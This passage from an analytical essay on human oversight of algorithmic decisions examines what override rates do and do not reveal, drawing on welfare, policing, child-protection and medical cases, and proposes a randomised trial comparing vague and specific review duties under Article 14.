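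### What a low override rate can mean

None of these percentages is a measure of good oversight. If e is the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong, H the reviewer's hit rate and F her false alarm rate, then

override rate = e × H + (1 − e) × F

An override rate alone is not enough to determine how accurate a system is, how carefully people review its decisions, or how easily they can change them. Suppose three aid offices each review 2,000 refusals in a month and overturn 60, or 3 percent. The first has an accurate system. The second has a passive caseworker who clicks through most files without examining them. In the third, a careful caseworker needs a form and her manager's signature for every change, so she overturns only the most obvious mistakes.

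| | Accurate system | Passive overseer | Costly procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals among the 2,000 | 64 | 300 | 300 |
| Wrong refusals overturned | 56 | 45 | 57 |
| Right refusals overturned | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| Typical review time | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Errors expected in a random sample of 200 unchanged refusals | 1 | 26 | 25 |
| Overrides upheld by a second reader | 93% | 75% | 95% |

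The random sample helps distinguish an accurate system from a passive or deterred overseer because it includes decisions the caseworker left unchanged. Review time and the share of overrides upheld then help distinguish a passive overseer from a deterred one. A caseworker who overturns only blatant mistakes will nearly always be right, so her record will look excellent in a report that leaves out the other 243 cases. The second reader must not know what the system or the caseworker decided, or she may side with one of them.

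Review time alone is weak evidence of how carefully someone checked a case. Ten minutes may include a phone call or a break, while thirty seconds is enough to properly check a refusal for a missing signature. Only extreme times, such as Cigna's 1.2 seconds, are conclusive. To test whether the procedure is the obstacle to overrides, the office could stop requiring the manager's signature for a month and see whether overrides rise and whether second readers still uphold them.

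In Poland, staff followed the profiling tool 99 times in 100, but the available figures suggest that this was not because it was accurate. Interviews were short, each change required a written reason, and staff had little faith in the tool. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44 percent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 percent wanted it changed. Staff probably decided that overriding the tool was not worth the effort, though the evidence does not show whether they were put off by the effort or simply passive. No one can sample "wrong" profiles, because the ministry never defined a correct one independently of the algorithm.

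None of the three further figures is public for VioGén. Eticas concludes that officers delegate their judgement to the system, and cites research suggesting that they question it less when their workload rises. This is plausible, but careful officers using a good form could also produce a 95 percent acceptance rate.

The outcomes do not settle it either. The Star reports that 8 percent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 percent of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. A low rating does not mean zero risk, so 14 percent may be what a calibrated tool would produce. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had one of those two ratings. But if most women in the system get low ratings, many deaths will occur among them even when the ratings are sound. An auditor would need the case files to find out in how many of the 55 cases an officer saw a warning that the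 form could not record.

Checking later whether an override was right is also harder in policing than in benefits. If an officer raises a woman's risk level, the police guard her more closely, and nothing happens, the record is the same whether the override saved her or was unnecessary. A second officer would have to assess the file before anyone knows the outcome.

A high override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were right. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied prescription alerts in American outpatient care. Doctors overrode about half of the alerts, and the researchers judged 53 percent of a sample of those overrides appropriate. The other 47 percent may have put patients at risk.

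Successful appeals can supplement these checks, but the decisions people appeal are not a random sample. The inspector general of the US health department found in 2018 that private Medicare insurers had reversed 75 percent of the refusals that patients or providers contested, but that only 1 percent of refusals were contested. This does not show that three quarters of all refusals were wrong.

### Whether vague duties reduce oversight

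Critics of Article 14 often assume that a vague duty leads to less oversight. This could mean that nobody reviews anything, that someone nominally reviews everything, or that people review the wrong cases. The field data provide much more evidence about some of these outcomes than others.

The available studies contain almost nothing on offices where nobody reviews cases, because those offices have no review times or override rates to publish. Researchers see only organisations with some procedure for human involvement. If vague triggers lead mainly to no review at all, these studies would not show it.

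Review of every case can be nominal even when it is clear when a person must act. At Cigna, every refusal required a doctor's review, and in Poland, counsellors interviewed every jobseeker. In both cases the organisation specified when staff had to step in but gave them only seconds or minutes to do it.

Where reviews were tied to an event that software or staff could recognise, such as a score of 18 or a child under four, they were concentrated on fewer cases. Allegheny also gave its staff independent information and the time to use it, with more than 80 decisions a day spread over a whole unit. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish system, supports the view that frontline oversight depends on more than the trigger. It identifies four types of factor that shape this oversight: organisation, professionalism, technology and policy, of which legal wording is at most a part.

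The data do not support the claim that vague criteria lead to fewer overrides. Allegheny leaves the reasons for rejecting its default to staff discretion, and staff rejected it in up to 39 percent of cases. The Polish ministry named a reason for changing a profile, and counsellors changed it in 0.58 percent of cases. But there are too few examples, with too many other differences between them, to conclude that vague criteria lead to more overrides.

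The best evidence that it matters to specify when people must review a case comes from a rule that Allegheny County narrowed. Before the county adopted the tool, it required a field screen for every household with a child under seven. In 2016 it lowered the limit to four. Among children whose reports staff closed without investigation, the rate of new reports within two months stayed the same overall. It rose by a small but statistically significant amount among those aged four to six, who no longer qualified for an automatic visit.

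This fits the idea that some of the lost visits had caught problems. The age pattern makes the evidence more convincing than a simple before-and-after comparison, because other changes in the county would have had to affect four- to six-year-olds in particular. The evidence is still only suggestive, because the tool arrived at the same time and may have worked differently for that age group, the effect was small, and a new report does not prove that the first decision was wrong. A home visit is also a different kind of review from checking an algorithm's output.

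### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to isolate the effect of legal wording on how often, or how well, people intervene. The cases above differ in country, software, staff, available time and the burden of disagreeing. Allegheny and federal probation each allow a comparison of rules within one institution, but the rules apply to different groups of children or offenders.

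A proper test would change only the review instructions. A national authority could recruit 40 aid offices that use the same system and randomly assign 20 of them instructions that repeat Article 14. The other 20 would get a list of the types of cases to review, such as every refusal and every income that differs from the tax record by more than 10 percent. Both groups would need the same number of caseworker hours, so that extra staff could not explain a difference between them.

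The Polish and Allegheny experience suggests that the effort of disagreeing matters, so the authority should vary that effort too. In half the offices of each group, an override would take one click, and in the other half it would require a written reason. This would show whether a list of occasions still helps when disagreeing takes more effort.

After six months, second readers who know neither the group nor the original decision would examine 200 random refusals from each office. Suppose 5 percent of the letters were wrong under the open wording and 3 percent under the list. With 4,000 refusals in each group, the standard error of the difference would be 0.44 percentage points if every file were independent. But files from one office resemble each other because the same people handle them, and even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the standard error to about 0.76 points. The trial would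 probably still detect a difference of 2 points, but might miss a difference of 1 point. The authority should also sample the grants, in case the list helps families with refusals by drawing attention away from other errors.

Researchers can't randomly assign a statute, but a provider can come close to a randomised trial by introducing a review rule in its instructions for use on different dates for different customers. Researchers could then compare offices before and after the change with offices still waiting for it. Rittenhouse and colleagues made a similar comparison between reports that the Allegheny tool affected and reports it did not. The dates would have to be unrelated to how well the offices work. If the most careful offices ask for the rule first, their better results will look like an effect of the rule's wording.
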